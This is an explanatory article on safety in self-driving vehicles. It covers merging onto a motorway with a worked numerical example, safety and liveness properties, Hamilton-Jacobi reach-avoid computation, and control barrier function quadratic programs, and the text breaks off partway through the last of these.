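# Reaching a moving goal without colliding: safety in self-driving vehicles

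## What is the conflict between reaching a goal and avoiding collisions?

In a self-driving vehicle, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. The software has to reach a goal, such as a street address, the next lane, a speed of 100 km/h, or a set distance behind the car ahead. It also has to keep the vehicle from hitting anything. Most of the time one action serves both aims. They conflict when getting closer to the goal uses up the road the vehicle would need to stop. This happens more readily when the goal is moving, because the vehicle cannot take as long as it likes to reach it.

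In engineering terms, the state is the set of numbers that describes the situation at one instant: the position, heading and speed of the vehicle and of the road users around it. An action is whatever the software can set at that instant, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. The controller is the component that selects the action, and its policy is the rule that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does. A policy may be a formula, a list of cases or a neural network. The ego vehicle is the one whose controller is under discussion.

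### The layers of a driving system

*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) divides the decision-making of a typical self-driving car into four layers. Route planning uses the destination and a road map to produce waypoints, which the vehicle should pass in order. The behavioural layer uses those waypoints, along with the road users and signs that the sensors detect, to choose a local task, such as following the lane, changing lanes, negotiating an intersection or parking. The motion planner turns that task into a path, or into a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. Feedback control then compares the vehicle's actual motion with the planned motion and corrects the error through steering, throttle and brake.

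The scheme has lasted. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, still describe route, behaviour and trajectory planning as a widely adopted pipeline, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) sets out much the same three stages. Hu and colleagues write the trajectory planner's job as an optimisation over the next N steps:

minimise J₁(x₁, u₁) + … + J_{N−1}(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + J_N(x_N)

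subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), limits on x_i and u_i, and x_i ∈ Ω_free

Here x_i is the state at step i, u_i the action, f the vehicle's dynamics, J the cost, and Ω_free the set of states that involve no collision. The goal normally enters through the cost, so a plan that ends far from the goal has a high cost. Collisions enter through the constraint, which rules out any plan that collides, however low its cost. Designers who train a policy by reward often add the two into a single sum instead, which changes the problem. The formula covers only N steps, so a trajectory can stay inside Ω_free for all of them and still finish in a state from which every continuation ends in a crash.

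End-to-end systems replace several of these layers with one neural network, but they still use a goal. The network in *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) receives a GPS target point, expressed relative to the ego vehicle, and outputs one set of waypoints for the path and another for the speed. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), trajectories have become the dominant output of such networks; a separate controller can then convert them into steering and braking.

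So every layer below the top receives its goal from the layer above, and that goal changes while the vehicle drives. In Autoware, an open-source driving platform, the overall task is to start from rest, reach a given pose (a position and heading) and stop there. Further down, as *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes, the controller receives the vehicle's state continuously and adjusts its commands at each step to track the planned waypoints. The moving goals that come up most often in driving are these:

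- A set speed. It stays constant until a passenger, a speed-limit sign or the behavioural layer changes it, and then it jumps.
- The car ahead, which the ego vehicle follows at a chosen headway, the time it would take to cover the space between them at its present speed. The goal is a point some way behind another car's bumper, and it moves as that car's driver pleases.
- A gap in the next lane. It travels with the traffic, and the drivers on either side of it can widen or close it. There may be several to choose from: *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies a merge with five, where the vehicle must settle on one before the lanes converge.
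- A waypoint on the planned trajectory, which shifts with each new plan.
- A pick-up point. The passenger walks on, or a delivery van takes the kerb space, and the vehicle needs a new point at short notice.

### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two types of property that must be proved to show that a program running several processes at once is correct. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For a self-driving vehicle, "never touch another road user" is a safety property and "eventually reach the pick-up point" is a liveness property.

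These definitions were informal. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) dates his rigorous definition of safety to 1984 and credits the rigorous definition of liveness to Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. Alpern and Schneider treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a sequence in P. The bad thing therefore happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole sequence in P, so the good thing always remains possible. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

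The simplest kind of safety property is a safety constraint, a condition that must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance to every other road user. A car parked in a garage satisfies every such constraint but no liveness requirement, such as eventually reaching its goal. If a specification contains only safety constraints, a controller can therefore satisfy it trivially by stopping short of the goal and staying there, which is known as deadlock.

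The driving task needs both halves, and Alpern and Schneider discuss the right combination under the name "Until": eventually an event of one type happens, and all events before it are of another type. Put "arrival" for the one and "collision-free motion" for the other, and the result is the task of a self-driving car. (Control theorists call the states from which a vehicle can achieve this the reach-avoid set.)

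The formal definition of liveness allows β to be any sequence of states, including sequences that no car could drive. Real vehicles have mass and limited grip, so a car that has hit nothing may already be unable to avoid a collision. Adding a deadline can also turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Merge eventually" is a liveness property, but "merge before the ramp ends" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because once the vehicle has passed the end of the ramp without merging, no later event can repair the failure. This classification also fits the physical danger, since a vehicle that runs out of ramp at speed may well crash.

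### A merge, worked through

A vehicle's stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2b), where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and b is the deceleration they then produce. *Sight Distance*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's design guidance, gives the same formula in feet and miles per hour.

Road engineers estimate stopping distance cautiously. FHWA's *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a chapter of guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration, reports a standard reaction time of 2.5 s and a deceleration of 0.35 g (3.4 m/s²), which give a stopping distance of 570 ft (174 m) at 60 mph. The average driver needs only 320 ft. More recent measurements also suggest that the standard is cautious. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) used crashes and near-crashes recorded during ordinary driving, found a mean reaction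 time of 1.3 s with a 90th percentile of 2.2 s, and recommends lowering the standard to 2.2 s. Software can shorten the reaction time, but braking distance depends on tyres and road surface and grows with the square of the speed.

In this example, an ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a motorway entrance ramp, with 150 m of ramp left. A gap in the traffic in the next lane starts 10 m behind the vehicle and moves at 28 m/s. We assume the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², or about 0.4 g, which most vehicles can manage on wet pavement even with bald tyres, according to FHWA. We ignore the reaction delay and treat the vehicle and the gap as points.

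The gap is 160 m from the end of the ramp and reaches it after 160/28 = 5.7 s. To arrive at the same moment, the ego vehicle must cover 150 m in that time. At 20 m/s it would cover only 114 m, so it needs a constant acceleration of 2.19 m/s² to make up the difference. The table shows the ego vehicle's progress along the ramp.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Ramp left (m) | Braking distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
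| 0 | 20.0 | 150 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 22.2 | 129 | 62 |
| 2.0 | 24.4 | 106 | 74 |
| 2.8 | 26.1 | 85 | 85 |
| 4.0 | 28.8 | 53 | 103 |
| 5.7 | 32.5 | 0 | 132 |

The last two columns become equal at 2.8 s, the last moment at which the vehicle can abandon the merge and stop on the ramp. If it had stayed at 20 m/s, it could still have stopped as late as 5.0 s, when 50 m of ramp remained. But it would have missed the gap, which would have been 50 m past the end of the ramp when the vehicle reached that point.

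For the last 2.9 s, the accelerating vehicle depends on the gap staying open. If the driver behind the gap closes it at 4.0 s, and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² over the remaining 53 m, the ego vehicle still passes the end of the ramp at about 20 m/s, its starting speed. Stopping in time would take 7.9 m/s², or 0.8 g. According to FHWA, most vehicles can brake at 0.7 g or more in an emergency stop, but only some, with good tyres on good pavement, can reach 0.85 g or more. Another gap may open, or another driver may brake to let the vehicle in, but the controller cannot ensure either.

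When the vehicle sets out, a planner that looks 3 s ahead would find no collision on this trajectory, so it would need a further test. *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Li and Sifakis, 2020) provides one for a vehicle in a single lane. The braking distance must never exceed the free distance ahead, and the vehicle may speed up only to a speed from which it can still stop in the free distance that remains. For an acceleration a, a braking deceleration b, a free distance F and a present speed V, the highest permissible speed is √((2abF + bV²)/(a + b)). On the ramp this is 26.1 m/s, the speed in the table at 2.8 s. Traffic in the lane the vehicle is joining moves at 28 m/s, so under this rule the vehicle never reaches that speed unless it can accelerate at 3.7 m/s² or more.

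The vehicle could move over earlier if the gap is long enough, since on this trajectory it is never more than 10 m from the middle of the gap. But it would enter more slowly than the traffic, because it doesn't match the traffic's speed until 3.7 s, which is also after the last chance to stop. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) describes the general trade-off: merging early leaves a larger speed difference, which raises the risk of sudden braking and accidents, while merging late, at higher speed, requires a longer headway and makes a usable gap harder to find.

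### Where the conflict comes from

As the vehicle accelerates to reach its goal, the distance it needs to stop grows and the distance it has left shrinks. The difference between the two falls from 100 m to zero over the first 2.8 s.

The vehicle also has to merge before the ramp ends. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) says on-ramps are hard because space is constrained, the ramp's length limits the time to decide, and drivers in the main lane may not yield and have intentions the vehicle can only partly observe. Without the deadline, the controller could wait for better information. Human drivers are under the same pressure. Savolainen and colleagues measured higher acceleration rates on entrance lanes shorter than the national design guide recommends. The 150 m in the example is close to the shortest lanes in their field data, which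 ranged from 141 to 899 m.

A goal can disappear, as the gap did at 4.0 s in the example. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests a similar merge, in which the approaching car does not yield. Three comparison planners, which predict how the other car will respond to the ego vehicle's plan, collided in 15 to 25% of 20 runs. The paper attributes these collisions to over-optimistic predictions. Its own planner waited until the lane was safe before merging and had no collisions. Twenty runs is a small sample and the comparison was not independent, but the mechanism is the same as in the example, where a vehicle commits to a gap based on a prediction of what another car will do.

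A higher layer can also replace the goal. Suppose that after 2.0 s of acceleration the behavioural layer switches to another gap, 60 m behind the first. The ego vehicle is now too far forward and too fast. If it slows at a constant rate to meet the new gap at the end of the ramp, it arrives at 11.7 m/s beside traffic moving at 28 m/s. If the second gap had been the goal from the start, it would have arrived at 18.2 m/s. Neither merge is comfortable, but the change of goal makes the speed difference much larger, even though both commands were reasonable when the layer issued them.

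The goal also tends to lie next to the obstacle. If the vehicle is aiming for the middle of a gap between two cars, every metre by which it misses brings it closer to one of them. In car-following, the car ahead is both the goal and the obstacle, because the controller has to stay close to it without hitting it. When that car brakes, the target position moves back towards the ego vehicle.

### When caution is the hazard

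Until 2.8 s, the controller on the ramp can settle a doubtful case by slowing down, but this can make merging harder. A vehicle that has stopped at the end of the ramp has to enter 28 m/s traffic from rest. At 2.19 m/s² it takes 12.8 s to reach that speed, during which a car approaching from behind at a steady 28 m/s gains 179 m on it. The stopped vehicle therefore needs more than 6 s of empty road behind it, whereas the original merge needed only an ordinary gap. In dense traffic it may wait a long time. For this reason, Hu and colleagues require a planned trajectory to avoid both collisions and the loss of mobility that comes from excessive yielding.

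Researchers count such failures. In a slower test, a merge from an adjacent lane at about 3.4 m/s, *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* reports a merge rate of 75% for its planner and between 37.5% and 62.5% for the three planners it was compared with.

A missed merge delays the vehicle, but a half-finished manoeuvre can be dangerous. Wang and colleagues remark that a lack of performance can become a safety issue, for instance in overtaking. They offer no evidence for this, though simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose the ego vehicle is passing a lorry on a two-lane road. The lorry is doing 20 m/s and the ego vehicle 25 m/s, so the ego vehicle needs 6 s to gain the 30 m required before it can return to its lane. An oncoming car, also at 25 m/s, is 400 m away and will reach the ego vehicle in 8 s, which leaves a margin of 2 s.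 If the controller responds to the oncoming car by slowing to 22 m/s, the pass needs 15 s, but the two cars meet after 8.5 s. The vehicle could instead brake firmly and drop back behind the lorry, provided that it does so early and the driver behind has not already closed the gap.

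## From which states can a vehicle reach a moving goal without colliding?

The vehicle on the ramp could abandon its merge until 2.8 s, and after that it depended on the gap staying open. That result holds for one starting state and one trajectory. A designer needs the whole reach-avoid set, which contains every combination of position, speed and time from which the vehicle can still reach its goal without colliding. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after a type of partial differential equation, computes this set by working backwards in time from the deadline. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to moving goals and obstacles with almost no extra computation.

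### Distances to the goal and to the obstacle

In their first example, which is small enough to check by hand, a vehicle moves in a plane at speeds up to 0.5 and can change direction instantly. Its goal is a square of side 0.4 that moves straight down at speed 1.5, taking its centre from (0, 0.75) to (0, 0). An obstacle, a square of side 0.2, moves down ahead of the goal at speed 1, taking its centre from (0, 0) to (0, −0.5). The vehicle has from t = 0 to T = 0.5 to touch any part of the goal, and can travel at most 0.25 in that time.

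Two functions describe the task. The first, l(x, t), is the signed distance from state x to the goal at time t, which is positive outside the goal, zero on its edge and negative inside. The other, g(x, t), applies the same convention to the set of permitted states, so it is negative while the vehicle is clear of the obstacle and positive when the two overlap. For a vehicle at position (p, q), suitable functions are:

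l = max(|p|, |q − 0.75 + 1.5t|) − 0.2

g = 0.1 − max(|p|, |q + t|)

At t = 0, a vehicle at (0, −0.2) is 0.75 below the goal (l = 0.75) and 0.1 clear of the obstacle (g = −0.1).

Other functions work equally well if they have the right sign everywhere and change at a limited rate. The goal can also split into several pieces or vanish partway through, so the method can handle a gap that closes at a known time. However, the designer has to supply l and g for the whole period before the computation starts. If the goal's motion depends on what another driver decides, the designer has to model that driver as a second player.

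### Scoring one trajectory

Fisac and colleagues give each trajectory x(·) that starts at time t a single number, its outcome:

𝒱 = min over τ in [t, T] of max{ l(x(τ), τ), max over s in [t, τ] of g(x(s), s) }

Here τ is a possible arrival time. For each τ, the formula takes the larger of l at τ and the largest value of g up to then. The result is zero or less only if both are, which means that the vehicle is in the goal at τ and has broken no constraint on the way. The formula then takes the smallest result over all τ, which is zero or less if the vehicle reached the goal safely at some moment and positive if it never did.

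The table applies this to an invented trajectory, with distances in metres.

| Time (s) | l | g | Largest g so far | Larger of l and largest g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −4 | −4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The smallest number in the last column is −1, so the trajectory succeeds with a margin of 1 m. If the vehicle had instead hit something at 1 s, with g = 0.5, the largest g so far would have been at least 0.5 from then on, and the outcome would have been 0.5, a failure. Reaching the goal later cannot cancel an earlier collision, which matches Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

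### From one trajectory to every state

The value function V(x, t) is the best outcome the vehicle can secure from state x at time t. If something works against the vehicle, such as wind or another driver, V is the best outcome the vehicle can secure against that opponent's most harmful actions. Fisac and colleagues use "attacker" for the player trying to reach the goal and "defender" for the opponent. The reach-avoid set at time t contains every state x with V(x, t) ≤ 0.

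The set of states can depend on which player can react to the other. In the more cautious version, the defender can respond to the attacker's current action, but not to future ones. The resulting set is never larger than the one computed when the attacker can respond to the defender instead, so this version is the right choice for a safety guarantee.

Nobody could compute V by trying out every trajectory, because there are infinitely many. Fisac and colleagues prove instead that V is the only solution of this equation:

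max{ min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V }, g − V } = 0

with V(x, T) = max{ l(x, T), g(x, T) } at the deadline, and

H = min over a, max over b, of ∇V · f(x, a, b, t)

In these formulas, a is the vehicle's action, b is the opponent's, f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the gradient of V, which points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The Hamiltonian H is the rate of change of V due to movement when the vehicle tries to lower V and the opponent tries to raise it.

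V is never lower than g, because a vehicle that is already breaking the constraint cannot undo it. Where V is higher than g, it never exceeds l, because the vehicle can always count the present moment as its arrival time. Where V lies strictly between g and l, ∂V/∂t + H is zero, so V stays constant along the trajectory when both players act optimally.

Mathematicians call this a double-obstacle variational inequality. The "obstacles" are the functions l and g, which limit V from above and below, not objects on the road. V also has kinks where its derivatives do not exist, for example where passing an object on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right. The proof therefore uses viscosity solutions, a standard definition of when a function with kinks solves such an equation.

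### Working backwards on a grid

The computer stores V at the points of a grid. It sets V to max{l, g} at the deadline and then moves back in time by steps of length Δt. At each step it updates every grid point in three stages:

1. Propagation: replace V with V + Δt·H.
2. Goal: replace V with l if l is smaller.
3. Constraint: replace V with g if g is larger.

In the example, the left edge of the goal is at p = −0.2 at T = 0.5, so l = 0.1 at the grid point (−0.3, 0). The obstacle is far away (g = −0.4), and V starts at 0.1. There is no opponent, so H is −0.5 times the length of the gradient, which is 1 at this point. With Δt = 0.01, propagation lowers V to 0.095. The goal and constraint stages do not change it, because l is still 0.1 and g is still negative. Each further step lowers V by 0.005, the distance the vehicle can travel in that time, until V reaches zero at t = 0.3. A vehicle at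 this point can therefore reach the goal if it sets off at t = 0.3 or earlier. Direct calculation gives the same result, since covering a distance of 0.1 at speed 0.5 takes 0.2, which is the time between t = 0.3 and T = 0.5.

Computing H requires finding the action that lowers V fastest, so the computation also produces a controller. A vehicle that starts inside the reach-avoid set and takes this action in every state will reach the goal safely, whatever the defender does.

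### The reach-avoid set in the example

At t = 0 the set extends sideways to p = ±0.45, because the goal's edges finish at ±0.2 and the vehicle can travel 0.25. The set narrows higher up, along slanted edges towards the goal's top corners. A vehicle at (−0.3, 0.9) is only 0.1 from the goal but can never catch it, because the goal moves down three times as fast as the vehicle can. A vehicle at (−0.15, −0.4) starts 0.95 from the goal but reaches it with time to spare, because the goal moves down towards it and the vehicle only has to move up by 0.2.

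The vehicle cannot avoid a collision if it is in a triangular region directly below the obstacle. The vehicle at (0, −0.2) is in this region. It needs 0.2 units of time to move sideways out of the obstacle's path, but the obstacle arrives after 0.1. If it moves straight down instead, the obstacle catches it after 0.2, and a diagonal course also leads to a collision.

Fisac and colleagues derive a slope of √3 for the triangle's sides, which puts its tip about 0.17 below the obstacle. From the tip, the vehicle can escape only by heading 30° below the horizontal, to the left or right, which takes it away from the goal. On the centre line, a vehicle that starts between 0.17 and 0.29 below the obstacle can get around it and still reach the goal by the deadline. One that starts closer to the obstacle gets hit, even though it is nearer to the goal, and one that starts further away cannot reach the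 goal in time.

At (0, −0.2), the vehicle has not yet hit anything, and g is negative. A controller that checked only g would detect no problem, but V is already positive.

Geometry gives the exact boundary in this example, so Fisac and colleagues could measure the grid method's error. They ran the method on six grids, with 51 to 301 points in each dimension, and compared the results with the exact boundary at about 20,000 points. On every grid, the average error was about a tenth of the grid spacing and the largest error was about half the spacing. A safety margin of half a cell would therefore have covered the numerical error in this example. Most realistic vehicle models have no exact solution to check against, so a designer would have to estimate the margin by refining the grid.

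### What it costs to let the goal move

Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, had already solved the problem for a fixed goal and a fixed avoid set. In one version, the vehicle must be in the goal at the final time. In the other, it may arrive at any time before then. For the second version, they gave the controller an imaginary extra input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the system's speed. Setting it to 0 freezes the system, so a vehicle that arrives early can wait in the goal until the final time, and the problem reduces to the first version. This does not work for a moving goal, which would move away from the frozen vehicle. The goal stage in the later algorithm avoids this problem by comparing V with the current l at every step.

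Another approach was to treat time as an extra component of the state, so that a moving goal becomes a fixed region in a larger space. Fisac and colleagues credit this method to Bokanowski and Zidani. Its drawback is that adding the time dimension multiplies the size of the grid by the number of points along that dimension.

The comparison of the two methods used a game with an active defender. The attacker moves in a square at a speed of up to 2. The defender moves along a vertical line at up to 3 and intercepts the attacker by coming within 0.1 of it. The goal moves up at 1.5, while an obstacle grows downwards at 0.5 and narrows the passage beneath it. The state consists of the attacker's two coordinates and the defender's height.

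With time as a fourth dimension, the computation took about 1 hour 50 minutes on a laptop, using a grid with 45 points in each dimension (4.1 million in all). The new method took about 3 minutes on a three-dimensional grid with 51 points in each dimension (133,000 in all). The boundaries computed by the two methods agreed to within one grid cell. Fisac and colleagues describe the gain as two orders of magnitude, but the times they report differ by a factor of about 37.

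The set also depends on where the defender starts. A defender who starts near the bottom can block the passage under the obstacle, so no attacker in the lower left of the square has a guaranteed route, though many in the upper left do. If the defender starts near the top, some attackers in the lower left can get through, but only if they start close to the passage, because it is closing and the goal is moving away from it. In traffic, the defender would be another driver, who would rarely try this hard to stop someone from reaching a gap.

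### After the vehicle reaches the goal

In the invented trajectory above, the vehicle reaches the goal at 2 s and hits something at 4 s, yet its outcome is −1, a success. The formula for 𝒱 counts collisions only up to the arrival time. Fisac and colleagues point this out and give an alternative, although they do not go on to solve it:

𝒲 = max{ min over τ in [t, T] of l(x(τ), τ), max over τ in [t, T] of g(x(τ), τ) }

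This takes the larger of two values, the closest approach to the goal and the worst constraint value over the whole period, so it is zero or less only when both are. For the invented trajectory it gives max{−1, 1} = 1, so the trajectory fails.

The difference matters for a car that enters a gap, because it then has to drive on in traffic. The vehicle on the ramp reached the gap at 32.5 m/s, while the traffic was moving at 28 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as it is in the lane, it gains 4.5²/(2 × 4) = 2.5 m on the car in front before their speeds match. With less than 2.5 m between them, it will hit that car within about a second of merging, but if the goal is simply "in the gap", the merge still counts as a success under 𝒱. Under 𝒲, it counts as a failure only if the period T is long enough to include the collision, which it isn't if T ends when the ramp does.

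A designer can correct this by restricting the goal to states from which the vehicle can stay safe afterwards. In the merge, the goal would then depend on speed as well as position, because a vehicle that enters faster than the traffic must enter further back.

Gong, Li and Herbert (2025), in *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets*, also point out that the standard method guarantees nothing after the vehicle reaches the goal or after the time horizon ends. They require the system to avoid a given obstacle for all time and, after the last goal, to settle at a chosen point or in the smallest region around it where the controller can keep the system despite disturbances. For a merging car, the point could be a set distance behind the car in front, at the same speed.

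The method computes a separate value function for each part of the task and uses it to find the actions that keep that part achievable. Well inside a goal's reachable set, the vehicle can take any action for a short time, but on the boundary only some actions keep the goal reachable. The controller chooses from the allowed actions, and the algorithm simulates forwards to find starting states from which the whole task succeeds. It may miss some of these states, so the set it returns is conservative.

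Even a simple system may be impossible to stabilise from some states. Gong and colleagues use a cart whose position x changes at the rate x + u, where the controller can choose any u between −1 and 1. The controller can bring the cart back to zero from any position strictly between −1 and 1. Beyond those limits, the cart moves away from zero whatever the controller does. The cart might easily reach a goal at x = 1.5, but it could not stay there.

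### Grids and the number of dimensions

The size of the grid is the main obstacle to using this method on a real car. With 51 points per dimension, a three-dimensional problem has 133,000 grid points, a four-dimensional one 6.8 million and a six-dimensional one 17.6 billion. The example vehicle had only two state components because it could change direction instantly. A basic model of a car also needs heading and speed, and each additional road user who can make decisions adds more components.

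Landry, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Reach-Avoid Problems via Sum-of-Squares Optimization and Dynamic Programming*, replace the grid with polynomials. They look for a polynomial value function and a polynomial controller that meet four conditions:

- At the deadline, the reach-avoid set coincides with the goal.
- On the edge of the set, outside the goal, the controller keeps the system in the set whatever the disturbance does.
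- No state in the set violates the safety constraint, apart from states already in the goal.
- The controller never demands more than the vehicle can do.

Each condition requires a polynomial to be non-negative over a region, which is hard to check in general. It is much easier to check whether a polynomial is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1. Standard optimisation software can search for such sums. Like the grid method, the algorithm works backwards one time step at a time.

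The method can leave out states from which the vehicle would succeed, because a polynomial can be non-negative without being a sum of squares and because the search may end at a poor solution. It also requires the vehicle's dynamics to be polynomial or approximated by polynomials. Landry and colleagues compared it with the grid method on a four-dimensional game between two players who can change direction instantly, and their set was a cautious approximation of the grid's. They then computed a six-dimensional set for two simple cars, one of which tries to reach a target region while the other may do anything, including drift into its lane. They describe the grid method as intractable for this problem.

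A smaller set is a particular problem when the goal is next to an obstacle, because the states that the approximation leaves out may be the only ones that lead to the goal. Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024) address this case in *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation*. The vehicle starts near the goal but must first get past tightly spaced obstacles, which are typically less than the vehicle's width from the goal. They plan with a simplified, piecewise affine model, which divides the states into regions. Within each region, a vehicle in state x moves next to state Cx + d, where the matrix C and vector d are fixed. If the goal is described by linear inequalities Ay ≤ b, the states that reach it in one step are those with ACx ≤ b − Ad, which is again a set of linear inequalities. The algorithm can repeat this step as often as necessary without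 adding approximation error. It then allows for the difference between the planned path and the one a more detailed vehicle model would follow.

Chung and colleagues' most striking demonstration is parallel parking by drifting. In simulation, a vehicle with a six-dimensional model slides sideways into a space between two parked cars. The method computes a set of starting states and plans for which the vehicle reaches the space without touching either car. The set is small, which they take as a sign of how difficult the manoeuvre is. The guarantee covers only the models and tracking errors they assumed. The method treats the obstacles as stationary and fixes the arrival time in advance, so it does not yet apply to a moving gap. They leave moving obstacles for later work because handling them requires predicting how other road users will move.

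A neural network can also take the place of the grid, usually at the expense of the guarantee.

### Several goals in order

A route usually contains more than one goal, and reaching the first can make the next impossible to reach. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Chen, Li and Yin, December 2025) presents a method for visiting a list of regions in a given order before a deadline, with a separate safety constraint for each leg.

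Chen and colleagues begin with the last goal and compute its reach-avoid set in the usual way. The vehicle must reach the second-to-last goal while the last one is still within reach, so the target for that leg is the overlap between the second-to-last goal's region and the last goal's reach-avoid set. This overlap changes as time runs out, so it is a moving goal even if both regions are stationary, and the equation that Fisac and colleagues derived applies directly. The algorithm repeats this step back to the first goal. Chen and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the set of states from which the whole task is possible.

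In the first test, a robot with a top speed of 1 had 10 time units to visit one circle and then another, while staying inside a larger circle. The two circles were 8 apart at their closest points. A robot that started 5 from the first circle could reach it in 5 time units but would need at least 13 to visit both. The combined calculation excluded this start, which a planner that considered only the first goal would accept. The computed set of feasible starting positions matched the exact solution. The second test had three goals, two obstacles and a robot described by its position and heading.

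In both tests, computing the value functions before the drive took a few seconds on one graphics card. While the robot moves, the controller only has to solve a small optimisation problem that keeps the current value function from getting worse. In the first test, this took 0.009 s on average, and the control interval was 0.1 s. That is fast enough for driving, but these models have only two or three dimensions. A goal that the designer did not foresee would also require new value functions.

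The same construction can keep a merging car safe after it enters a gap in traffic. If the second goal is a safe following distance behind the car in front, and the constraint while moving toward that goal rules out collisions, the merging car may enter the gap only in states from which it can reach that distance without colliding.

### Constraints that may give way for a time

So far every constraint has been absolute, which is right for collisions but too strict for some other limits. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) distinguishes hard constraints, which the system must never break, from soft ones, such as passenger comfort and recommended speeds, which it may break for a total of at most Q units of time.

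The ramp shows what such a budget can achieve. Suppose that braking harder than 2 m/s² is uncomfortable, although the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s². If the comfort limit is absolute, the accelerating vehicle must abandon the merge by 1.1 s in order to stop on the ramp. If it may exceed the limit for 6.5 s, the time it takes to stop from 26.1 m/s at full braking, it can wait until 2.8 s. (The state would have to include the vehicle's deceleration, because the constraints apply to states.)

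Mballo and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state as an extra component. It starts at Q, falls at a rate of 1 while the system is breaking the soft constraint, and otherwise stays constant. To succeed, the system must reach the goal without ever breaking the hard constraint, and on arrival it must satisfy the soft constraint and have a remaining budget of at least zero. With Q = 0 the result is the ordinary reach-avoid set, and a larger Q never makes the set smaller. The designer can also find the smallest budget that makes the task possible from a given state.

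The rate at which the budget falls jumps from 0 to 1 when the system crosses the soft limit. This makes the value function discontinuous, which grid methods handle badly. Mballo and colleagues therefore let the rate rise gradually over a narrow band outside the limit. This alone would undercount short or slight violations, so they also require an extra margin. Every state in the resulting set meets the exact conditions, and the set approaches the true one as the band narrows.

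The method was tested in wind on a simple aircraft landing model and on a fixed-wing aircraft making an emergency descent after losing propulsion. For a car, the budget would add another dimension to a grid that is already too large.

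## What does a controller do when the goal and the safe distance require opposite actions?

Suppose a car with a set speed of 24 m/s comes up behind one travelling at 14 m/s. It must brake to keep a safe distance, but then it can't hold its set speed. A reach-avoid set would show whether the car can still manage both, but the grids needed to compute one are too large for a realistic car model, and the controller needs a new action many times a second. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) replaces this long calculation with a small optimisation problem that the controller solves at every step. The chosen action must keep the vehicle safe but may fall short of the goal. The paper's main example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and slows down behind a slower car.

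### One function for the goal and one for safety

The method applies to vehicles whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)u, where the action u enters linearly. In cruise control, the state consists of the ego vehicle's speed v, the lead car's speed v_L and the gap D between them. If we leave out drag, which Ames and colleagues include, v changes at the rate a (the acceleration the controller sets) and D changes at the rate v_L − v.

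A control Lyapunov function V(x) measures distance from the goal. (This V is not the value function of the previous section.) The function is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and in every state some available action achieves V̇ ≤ −cV, where V̇ is the rate of change of V and c is a positive constant. A controller that always takes such an action brings V towards zero at least as fast as e^(−ct). For a set speed v_d, Ames and colleagues use V = (v − v_d)². Its rate of change is 2(v − v_d)a, so a car below its set speed meets the condition by accelerating at c(v_d − v)/2 or more.

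A control barrier function h(x) is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In every safe state, some available action must achieve

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive constant γ. Then h never falls below h(0)e^(−γt), so a vehicle that starts in a safe state stays in one. Control theorists call such a set of states forward invariant.

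Earlier work often required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which prevents the vehicle from moving closer to the edge. A controller can instead enforce the constraint only once h reaches zero, but its action then changes abruptly at the edge and may switch rapidly back and forth. Requiring ḣ ≥ −α(h) lets h fall quickly while it is large but makes it level off as it nears zero.

### The quadratic program

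At each step, the controller measures the state and solves this problem for the action u and a slack variable δ:

minimise |u|² + pδ²

subject to

∇V · (f + Gu) + cV ≤ δ (goal)

∇h · (f + Gu) ≥ −γh (safety)

u within the limits of the engine and brakes

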